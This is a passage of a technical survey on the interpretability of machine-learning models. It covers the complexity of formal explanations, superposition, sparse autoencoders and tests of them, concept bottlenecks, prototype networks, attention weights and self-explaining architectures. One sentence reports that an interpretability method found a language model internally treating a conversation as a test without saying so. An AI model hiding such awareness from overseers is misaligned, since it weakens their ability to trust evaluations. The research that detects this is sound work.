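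Barceló and colleagues use the same puzzle in their proof and show that ReLU units can compute the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. This makes even checking a proposed sufficient reason hard, because it requires confirming that no combination of the remaining inputs changes the answer. Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires searching through candidate sets and running this check, itself a search, on each one.

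These proofs need only a few layers, so the standard complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which measures separately how the running time depends on a small number, here the number of changes k. Solving the camera problem with k cameras takes about 2^k steps for each unit of the map's size, so solving it for ten cameras is feasible even in a large town. Other NP-complete problems seem to have no method of this kind, and researchers sort them into a hierarchy of levels.

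For networks with six layers, finding the fewest changes is no harder than level 10 of one such hierarchy. For networks with 36 layers, it is at least as hard as anything in level 11. If the levels differ, as researchers assume, the deeper networks are harder to explain. The proof applies to networks whose weights have few digits, and it doesn't establish that 12 layers are harder than six.

### Explaining the whole model

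The four questions are local, meaning that they concern one decision or one partial input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied global versions as well. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible input, so the features outside it never make a difference. This changes the difficulty of finding the smallest one:

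| Model | One decision | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams and trees | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Linear classifiers | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| ReLU networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global problem is easier for trees and networks because it has only one possible answer. A single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons with no unnecessary features, but a model has only one such global reason, which consists of every feature that affects at least one of its decisions. A computer can therefore find it by testing the features one by one.

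For linear classifiers, it is hard even to test whether a feature can ever change the decision. Suppose a loan applicant needs 20 points for approval, having a guarantor is worth one point, and every other feature is worth an even number of points. The guarantor would matter only to an applicant with exactly 19 points from the other features, and even numbers cannot add up to 19, so it never matters. In general, though, deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete.

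Bassan and colleagues take this as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, but that is a lot to conclude from one question. Someone who has the list of points knows the model's complete formula, and whether a one-point feature ever changes a decision is a minor detail of it. In most models, nearly every feature affects the decision for some input, so the global reason may include them all.

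### Approximate answers

Even nearly optimal explanations can be too hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues studied a common way of searching for changes that lead to a desired prediction, which minimises the sum of a penalty for the changes and the squared error of the resulting prediction. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within even a factor of the best one that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for yes-or-no inputs and for networks with only one hidden layer, as well as for averages of trees and for nearest-neighbour models.

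Another option is to relax what counts as a reason. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, note that exact sufficient reasons are often too large to be practical because people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables. A probabilistic reason only has to preserve the answer for a large enough share of completions. In the points example, "has a stable job" preserves the approval in six of eight completions, or 75%.

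Relaxing the requirement makes the computation harder in one respect, because fixing another feature can lower the share. Nine of the 16 possible applicants get the loan (56%), but only four of the eight without a guarantor do (50%). Adding "no guarantor" to an empty explanation of the applicant's approval therefore lowers the share, so a method that removes one feature at a time may stop too early.

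*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that small explanations can be hard even to approximate for decision trees. With 10,000 features, for example, fixing ten of them might preserve a tree's answer in at least 75% of cases, or it might take at least 9,990 to preserve the answer in even 25%. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can distinguish these two kinds of tree in general.

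Averaging over all inputs removes the difficulty. In the example, two randomly chosen applicants get the same decision 50.8% of the time, and this rises to 51.6% if they give the same answer about a guarantor. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that adding a feature never lowers this average. So if removing any single feature would bring the average below the target, removing any group of features would too. For a fixed set of data, a computer can therefore find a global reason without superfluous features in polynomial time, even for a neural network. If the features are independent, it can also find one whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For single decisions, Bassan and colleagues proved that no such bound is possible in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

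Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed data set covers only a negligible part of a large input space. Their own method covers all possible inputs if the features are independent and each has a limited number of values. It queries the model as a black box and finds a set of at most k features whose average is close to the best possible, but the guaranteed running time rises steeply with k. The result is also only a list of features. An applicant could learn from it that income and debt together determine 95% of a bank's decisions, but not which incomes and debts lead to approval.

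### Combining simple models

Models that are easy to explain individually can be hard to explain in combination. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that combining two linear classifiers is enough to make it hard to find the fewest changes that flip a decision or to check whether a reason is sufficient. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a network. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if two classifiers both accept it, one requiring a total of at least 100 and the other a total of at most 100. The bank then approves only totals of exactly 100, and finding weights that add up to an exact total is the hard problem from the guarantor example.

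Combining trees causes less difficulty. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations of leaves, and a computer can check them all. For 500 such trees, the number is about 10⁹⁰³. Most of the questions can therefore be answered in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is already hard for one tree. Making the individual trees smaller does not help if there are many of them, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. A person might well prefer the shallow trees, and would probably also find two short lists of weights easier to read than three trees with 64 leaves each.

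*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) examines additive networks, in which a separate small network computes each feature's contribution. Without interactions, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of features, though each check can itself be hard. Refaeli and colleagues proved that allowing interactions within groups of a small fixed size makes the problem as hard as it is for ordinary networks.

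They also found two ways around this. One is to limit how much the groups overlap. The other is to require a stricter kind of reason, which must hold even if a shared feature takes a different value in each group. Such a reason is always valid but may be longer than necessary. On nine benchmarks, the new methods produced much smaller explanations than the usual approach of removing features one at a time, and were often faster.

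### Hard for a computer, hard for a reader

All of these hardness results describe the worst case. A class of models is hard if no fast method works on every model in it, including unusual ones such as networks built to encode puzzles. A bank's trained network may be much easier. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed changes guaranteed to reverse an answer. For example, if the applicant with seven points lost both the job and the savings and still had no guarantor, the bank would refuse whatever the record of late payments. Ignatiev and colleagues found the computation practical for the boosted trees and ReLU networks they tested. Artelt and colleagues likewise note that explanations from methods without guarantees are often useful, and call for more research on average cases.

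Some results depend on the assumption that features are yes-or-no. Artelt and colleagues report that for nearest-neighbour models, finding the closest input with a different answer is NP-complete when the features are yes-or-no, but takes polynomial time when they are continuous and closeness means straight-line distance. However, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the smallest sufficient reason is just as hard to find for networks with continuous inputs.

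The classes also describe how the work grows, not how much a given model requires. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, even though networks as a class are hard to explain exactly. A linear classifier is easy to explain exactly even with a million features, because sorting its weights takes about 20 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. The condition that linear models must have few features to be explainable therefore comes from the limits of human readers rather than computers.

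An explanation that is fast to compute can also be too long for anyone to use. Suppose a model has a million yes-or-no features, all with the same weight, and answers "yes" if more than half of them are "yes". When every feature of an input is "yes", a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason almost at once, but that reason contains 500,001 features.

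## What the features inside a deep network stand for

A list of weights or a sufficient reason explains a decision only if the features it refers to mean something to the reader. Income and debt payments do, but deep networks usually process photographs or text, so their input features are pixels or tokens.

### Pixels and word vectors

Lipton counted raw inputs in deep networks' favour because a pixel's brightness has a literal meaning, but that meaning is of little use. In an image of a handwritten 7, the pixel in row 10 and column 14 may be part of the stroke. If the digit were slightly further to the left, the same pixel would be background, and the image would still show a 7. A weight of 0.3 on that pixel means that brightness there raises the score, but it does not show which property of a 7 the classifier detects.

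Tokens have meanings, but a language model first turns each one into a list of numbers, its word vector, and a single number in that list has no meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can transform all the vectors, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. Suppose the vector for "loan" is (3, 1) and the next layer multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 2, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. One could instead store the sum and difference of the two numbers, which makes the vector (4, 2), and change the weights to 1.5 and −0.5. The result is still 6 − 1 = 5, and the two versions agree for every other word too. The second weight has changed from positive to negative, but the model behaves exactly as before, so one can't infer anything about the word from that weight's sign.

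### Features that a network builds

The hidden layers of a deep network compute new quantities from the inputs, and some of these are easier to understand than raw pixels. In InceptionV1, a closely studied image network, some units in the early layers respond to curves. If every unit in the last hidden layer stood for something like a snout or a floppy ear, the final step would be an ordinary linear classifier with features people can understand. Whether a deep network is explainable would then depend mostly on whether people can understand the features it learns.

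A deep network can represent a learned feature with a single unit or with a direction, which is a fixed combination of units. In some sets of word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction stands for gender. Many researchers therefore assume that a layer's activations (the outputs of its units) are a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

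Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a learned feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as a property that people can understand, but this would exclude useful properties that nobody understands yet. They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and admit that this is slightly circular. Without a satisfactory definition, researchers have no list of correct features against which to check those they claim to have found in a real network.

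Many units also respond to several unrelated things. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) shows a unit in an image network that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. A weight on this unit is about as hard to interpret as a weight on a pixel.

### Three features in two units

The best-known explanation for mixed units is superposition, the storing of more features in a layer than it has units. Suppose a layer has only two units, which can take negative values, and has to record whether a text is in French, is about football or contains computer code. The network can give the three features directions at 120 degrees to each other:

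- French: (1, 0)
- Football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Code: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero, as a ReLU unit does:

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French | Football | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
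| French and football | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and a text with all three looks the same as a text with none. The first unit is positive for French and negative for both football and code, while the second is positive for football and negative for code. Neither unit stands for a single feature, although the layer represents three distinct ones.

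Superposition is useful when features are rare. If three features share two units and each occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. Giving each unit one feature and dropping the third would lose that feature in 100 texts in 10,000. If each feature occurred in half of all texts, two or more would occur together half the time, and sharing would be a poor choice.

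Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can store more features than they have units. They trained the networks to compress five artificial features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had units. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

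A unit that responds to several features does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored in two units along perpendicular directions. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features again.

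### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, a reader has to find the directions before reading anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much wider network that researchers train for this purpose. They first run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer for every token. The autoencoder then turns each x into a longer list z and tries to rebuild x from it:

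z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The entries of z are called latents. Each column of the table W₂ is a direction in the original layer, and the rebuilt activations x̂ are a sum of these directions, weighted by the latents. Training looks for the weights with the smallest average value of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the second part is the same kind of penalty as in the lasso, and sets most latents to zero for any one token. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest latents, a design known as TopK. In the example with three features, a perfect autoencoder would have three latents that reproduce the last three columns of the table for any text with at most one feature. It would have to find them from the activations alone, without knowing that the texts differ in language and topic.

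The last step is to name the latents. Usually, a language model reads the passages in which a latent is most active and writes a description such as "text in French", and researchers then test whether the description predicts when the latent is active in new passages.

In one typical setup, the layer has 2,304 units and the autoencoder has 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 are active for each token. Training the autoencoder takes 500 million tokens.

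The penalty can also favor the wrong features. Suppose the layer has one direction for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". The natural solution is a latent for each direction, with both active whenever "short" appears. But a single latent for "short, including its initial S" rebuilds the activations equally well and incurs a smaller penalty, so training may produce it instead. The latent for S-words then doesn't activate on "short", and its label is wrong for that word. Shi and colleagues describe this case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They also report that a newer design, which requires the earlier latents to rebuild the activations without the later ones, cut the measured rate of such errors from 0.49 to 0.05.

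### Testing the recovered features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, with the correct number of latents and correct sparsity. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a layer's activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong.

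For real activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was random. In one version, for instance, the directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
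| Descriptions predict when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single latent identifies a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that the directions are the network's own. It does not show that training is useless, because the remaining parts of the random versions still learned from the data. People are also easily convinced by descriptions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found one for 80% of a language model's own units and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

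Tests of sparse autoencoders can be faulty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks them against an artificial model with 16,384 known features. Shi and colleagues report that, on one widely used test, a dictionary made of true features with exactly the right activations ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

The results are better where researchers know what the network must represent. Karvonen and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues, trained autoencoders on a network that predicts chess moves. The best autoencoders could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85 using only latents that reliably indicated a property of the board, such as a piece on a certain square. The same procedure on an untrained network scored 0.01, so the latents contained something the network had learned. However, linear classifiers trained on the activations scored 0.98. In a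 separate comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, logistic regression on the activations also beat classifiers built on latents on average, even with scarce or mislabelled data. A linear model is therefore usually the better tool for detecting a known concept, while an autoencoder is useful mainly for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Researchers disagree about whether two autoencoders find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and matched their latents one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% matched closely after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although the 5-million-token autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest-data one. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026),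 in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and found that many features of the small ones reappeared in all the larger ones. Their theory is that an autoencoder recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. This would fit both results and Korznikov and colleagues' finding that only common directions were recovered. If the theory is right, a reader could trust a latent for French text more than one for an unusual legal phrase.

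### Networks that follow a hidden decision tree

Even correctly labelled features are of limited use unless they help people predict what the network will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 networks whose correct explanation they knew. They trained copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer "yes" or "no" according to a randomly drawn decision tree. The questions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a policy. Each input described ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and horsepower. A tree of depth one used one of these fields, and a tree of depth four used four and tested all of them on every path. Zhong and colleagues kept only networks that followed their tree in at least 95% of cases.

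A language model, GPT-5.1, then saw ten inputs with the network's answers and wrote down the rule it thought the network followed. In most versions it also saw the output of one interpretability method for the same ten inputs. A second model applied the written rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the share of the network's answers that were predicted correctly when the networks had learned only to answer, and not to explain themselves. The last column is an F1 score, which is high only if the written rule names most of the relevant fields and few others:

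| Information available | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Relevant fields, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 34.0% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 38.0% |
| Examples and gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 56.7% |

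Gradients measure how much the network's preference for "yes" over "no" changes when the input changes very slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Only these two methods consistently beat using the examples alone. At depth one, every version that used a language model scored between 92% and 97%, which left little room for improvement. At depth four, all methods scored between 57% and 61%. Copying the answer of the most similar example, without any language model or interpretability method, scored 59%.

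The gradient methods still provided information at depth four. Relevance patching raised the score for naming the relevant fields by 22.7 points, compared with 6.1 points at depth one. Zhong and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to the difficulty of finding the exact thresholds. The small number of examples must also have contributed to the low scores at depth four. A complete tree of that depth has 16 leaves, so ten examples leave at least six leaves with no example, and someone who knew the right four fields would still have to guess there. Accuracy rose for all methods when there were more examples.

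Even at the easier task, scores based on the sparse autoencoders' latents distinguished fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance. Zhong and colleagues found that most methods other than gradients mainly reflected which field the text mentioned, rather than whether the field affected the answer. The autoencoders came from a public collection for the original Gemma models, so they may have lacked latents for the newly trained rules. An autoencoder trained on each new network might have done better.

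Some of the networks had also learned to give reasons. Asking for these reasons led to 81.8% accuracy when they were true, better than any method that examined the networks' internals. It led to 73.1% when the networks had learned to cite fields that played no part in the decision, slightly worse than the 75.0% from examples alone.

Any of these rules would fit on half a page as a decision tree, with at most four steps on any path. Zhong and colleagues do not assume that the networks store the rules as trees. The experiment still allows an unusually direct comparison between a tree that people can read and a network that they can't, because the two give the same answers in nearly every case.

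### Features found by a second model

A sparse autoencoder fails Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic explanations because the network's computation does not pass through it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly groups sparse autoencoders with post hoc methods rather than with networks trained from the start to have readable features.

Passing x̂ to the next layer instead of x would make the autoencoder part of the network's computation. The latents would then determine the answer, but the result would be a different and usually less accurate model. Researchers who trace computations through latents often add back the missing part, x − x̂, which preserves the answers exactly. However, the missing part has no labels and can be important. In one such analysis that Shi and colleagues cite, removing it severely disrupted the model. Rudin's objection to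 post hoc explanations applies to autoencoders as well, because the latents either explain a different model or leave part of the original unexplained.

Researchers can test a direction without the autoencoder that found it, by strengthening or removing the direction in the original network and checking whether the output changes as its label predicts. If a direction passes such tests, there is a good case that it belongs to the network and that the autoencoder was only a way of finding it. But each feature's status then depends on an experiment, whereas nobody needs an experiment to confirm that the loan classifier multiplies debt payments by −2. Passing one editing test is also not enough, since partly random directions did equally well in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison.

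Methods of this kind can be valuable without being intrinsic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model describes the activations in words, and another reconstructs them from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model represented a conversation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings by other means, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions.

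Units may be readable after all. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer seemed to make sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. For language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, report that units have short descriptions and that one can predict when they will be active. Units are part of the computation, so reading them would avoid the errors of a second model. However, Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and both works come from one company, Goodfire. People or AI agents would still have to write the descriptions after training, and these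 could be wrong.

Correctly labeling every part of a network would make it decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could simulate it. If each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers had 160 active latents, a full list for a single token would have 4,160 entries and would still leave out how the latents in one layer affect those in the next.

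## Networks built to be readable

Researchers can restrict a network before training so that people can read at least one part of its computation, rather than naming its features afterward. In most such designs, the readable part is the last step, and an ordinary deep network still produces the inputs to that step.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and then decides from those alone. Koh and colleagues proposed the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For a photograph of a bird, a deep network gives each concept, such as a hooked bill or a red wing, a score between 0 and 1. A second model, usually linear, then picks the species from the scores. Training minimises

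error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

so someone has to label the concepts in the training data as well as the species. The reader sees the concept scores with their weights and can also correct them. If the network has missed the hooked bill, a birdwatcher can set that score to 1 and get a new answer.

The loss of accuracy from using a bottleneck model varies by task. In Koh and colleagues' test with 200 bird species, an ordinary network misidentified about 17% of the photographs. A bottleneck model misidentified 20% when its two parts were trained together and 24% when they were trained separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

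Accuracy falls when the list leaves out a concept that matters. According to Parisini and colleagues, a missing concept can also disrupt the relations between the listed ones. They imagine someone who navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. A diver gets closer to both at once, which contradicts this relation unless depth is added to the list. They look for missing concepts by comparing the bottleneck's concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder and checking for contradictions of this kind. Other researchers let some information bypass the bottleneck, which restores accuracy but leaves part of the decision unexplained by the named concepts.

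Information can also get past the list by hiding in the scores, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose "stable job" is one of a bank's concepts, and applicants from the north default more often than those from the south, but region is not on the list. The network could give southerners with stable jobs a score of 0.93 and northerners with stable jobs 0.91. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly predicted. If the last step is

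50 × stable job − 46

then the southerners get 0.5 and a loan, while the northerners get −0.5 and a refusal. Region made the difference, but the explanation mentions only the job.

Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because any information that improves the answer lowers the total error. Koh and colleagues' separate training avoids this by training the last step on the true concept labels, which are exactly 0 or 1, so that step doesn't learn to exploit small differences in the predicted values. Some of the joint model's four-point advantage on the bird task may therefore come from leakage.

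Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. They used a network whose only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of handwritten digits that included neither. A second model could still use the scores to tell odd digits from even ones better than by guessing. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 leaves much less room for this extra information, but it also discards the network's uncertainty about a concept.

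Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that leakage leaves one kind of faithfulness intact. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its label is incomplete, but its weight still correctly predicts the effect of editing it, because the variable is part of the computation. A test that edits scores and checks the output will therefore not detect the leakage.

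### Parts that look alike

Prototype networks explain a decision by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. It learns several prototypes for each class and ties each one to a patch of a real training photograph. For a new photograph, it finds the patch closest to each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity score. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. For example, if a photograph of a bird has a similarity of 4.0 to a species' wing prototype and 2.5 to its head prototype, and each has a weight of 1.1, the species gets 4.4 + 2.75 = 7.15 points.

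ProtoPNet reached about 80% accuracy on the 200 bird species, compared with about 89% for the best ordinary networks at the time. The readable part works like the scoring systems in the section on linear models. But the similarity is a distance between two lists of numbers from a deep network, which doesn't show whether the two patches match in colour, shape or background, so readers have to supply a reason themselves by looking at the pictures. The boxes drawn on the photographs are also approximate, because a late unit in a convolutional network takes in a larger area than the patch it stands for.

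Hoffmann and colleagues tested the network's similarity scores in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They made the network match a prototype to an unrelated part of the bird by changing images so slightly that people would hardly notice. Image compression could also shift the scores. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and their ratings often disagreed with the network's. The explanations also made people trust wrong predictions.

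In response, some of the designers changed the training in a later version for mammograms. Radiologists marked the relevant tissue, and training penalised prototypes that activated on anything else. This helps the network use the right part of the image, but a reader still has to guess which property of the tissue it is comparing.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers soon used attention to make networks readable, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they seem to show how much each token mattered.

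Attention weights can mislead even though they are part of the computation. Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "slow", each with a value of −2, and all other words have a value of 0. Attention weights of 0.8 on "dull" and 0.1 on "slow" give −1.8, as do weights of 0.1 on "dull" and 0.8 on "slow". A reader would conclude that "dull" decided the first case and "slow" the second, but swapping the weights does not change the result. In later layers, the weights are also harder to interpret because the information stored at the position of "dull" already includes material from the words around it.

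In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the attention weights of text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They also found that very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, published the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one case at a time with the rest of the network frozen, so a trained network might never produce such weights. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones, which suggests that the originals had captured something about the task. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

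The last point is fair if an explanation only has to be one possible account of a decision. But a loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs weights that predict what happens when an input changes, and attention weights aren't guaranteed to do this.

### A new linear model for every input

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a deep network to output the weights of a linear model instead of a prediction. Each case gets its own weights, and the linear model then makes the prediction:

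score = w₁(x) × x₁ + … + w_d(x) × x_d + b(x)

The model is called "mesomorphic", after an intermediate state of matter, because it is both deep and linear. The explanation for a case lists each feature's weight times its value. The network produces this explanation in a single run, whereas most post hoc methods query a finished model many times.

On 35 public data sets with between 5 and 7,201 features, the mesomorphic network was significantly more accurate than logistic regression and single decision trees. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of boosted trees or an ordinary network with the same architecture. Kadra and colleagues therefore argue that the network provides explanations without losing accuracy.

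But the formula above does not restrict the model much, because any function can take this form in many ways. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, in thousands of euros, and equals income² − 9. An applicant who earns 2,000 euros scores −5. The network could produce this score with any of the following weights:

| Weight on income | Constant | Score | Income needed according to these weights |
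|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −5 | 4,500 |
| 4 | −13 | −5 | 3,250 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | No income is enough |

The applicant needs 3,000. None of the rows gives this answer, because the network outputs new weights as soon as the income changes. Only the second row has the correct slope at the applicant's current income. The formula for a region of a ReLU network always has the correct slope within that region, so in this respect an ordinary network can offer a better local explanation than a mesomorphic one. Training penalises large weights, which narrows the choice, but a small weight may not be the correct slope.

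Kadra and colleagues tested how far each linear model applies beyond its own case, using a dataset of two interlocking half-moons. A case's linear model correctly classified 84% of the points when tested on the ten nearest from each class, and 77% when tested on the nearest 200 from each class. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%.

They also measured faithfulness on three artificial data sets, by comparing the importance that a method gives each feature with the effect of removing that feature. A score of 1 is perfect:

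| Data | Mesomorphic network | Kernel SHAP | TabNet | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Piecewise constant or similar | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Non-linear | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Kernel SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates Shapley values, clearly outperformed the mesomorphic network's built-in explanation on the non-linear data, where a linear model would not have been enough. On a different measure, infidelity, the mesomorphic network did slightly better on the same data, so the ranking depends partly on the measure. TabNet explains its decisions by attention, and its scores were close to those of random weights. Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a feature lowers the model's output, which may partly explain TabNet's poor results.

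The weights are still useful for finding important features. On a data set of mushrooms, the network gave the largest impact to odour, which alone separates edible from poisonous mushrooms with over 98.5% accuracy. The weights don't show why a case received those weights and not others, and Kadra and colleagues don't claim to explain this. They call the network that generates the weights non-interpretable, and in an earlier version of the work, *Breaking the Paradox of Explainable Deep Learning* (2023), they postulated that people cannot comprehend deep networks at all. They aim to explain single predictions. A lender could tell an applicant how the points added up, but not why debt took more points off this applicant's score than off another's.

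*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) makes the first step of the network readable instead of the last. The model is g(Bx), where B is a table of weights that mixes the features and g is a deep network. Penalties remove unnecessary mixtures and features by setting whole rows and columns of B to zero, and a statistical test checks whether the remaining ones matter. On a data set about Alzheimer's disease, the prediction error was 30% lower than with other networks that select features. If one row of B gave income − 2 × payments, a reader would know that this quantity affects the decision, but not whether more of it always helps, because that depends on g.

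### Curves and logic gates

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a separate curve on every connection, and its units only add. Liu, Wang and colleagues popularised the design in *KAN* (2024). It takes its name from a theorem of the 1950s, according to which addition and curves of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several features on a bounded range. Multiplication, for example, follows from

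a × b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

A network can compute this with two hidden units, one for the sum and one for the difference. It needs four straight lines into the units and two parabolas out of them. A person who sees these six curves could recover the formula.

The number of curves grows quickly with the number of features. In the theorem's construction, d features need 2d + 1 hidden units and (d + 1)(2d + 1) curves, which means 15 curves for two features, 231 for ten and over 1.2 million for an image of 784 pixels. The theorem's curves can also be extremely jagged, so practical networks use smoother ones and often more layers. In those layers, each curve applies to a sum of earlier curves, so its input is no longer a named feature. Liu and colleagues' most convincing demonstrations are small networks that rediscover short formulas. They reported that training was typically about ten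 times slower than for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

Differentiable logic networks use yes-or-no tests and logic gates. The first layer compares features with thresholds, and each gate in the following layers combines two earlier answers. For example, a gate might output "yes" if income is above 2,000 euros and payments are not above 1,000. Only 16 different gates are possible, because each gate answers yes or no to each of four input combinations. The last layer counts the "yes" outputs assigned to each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

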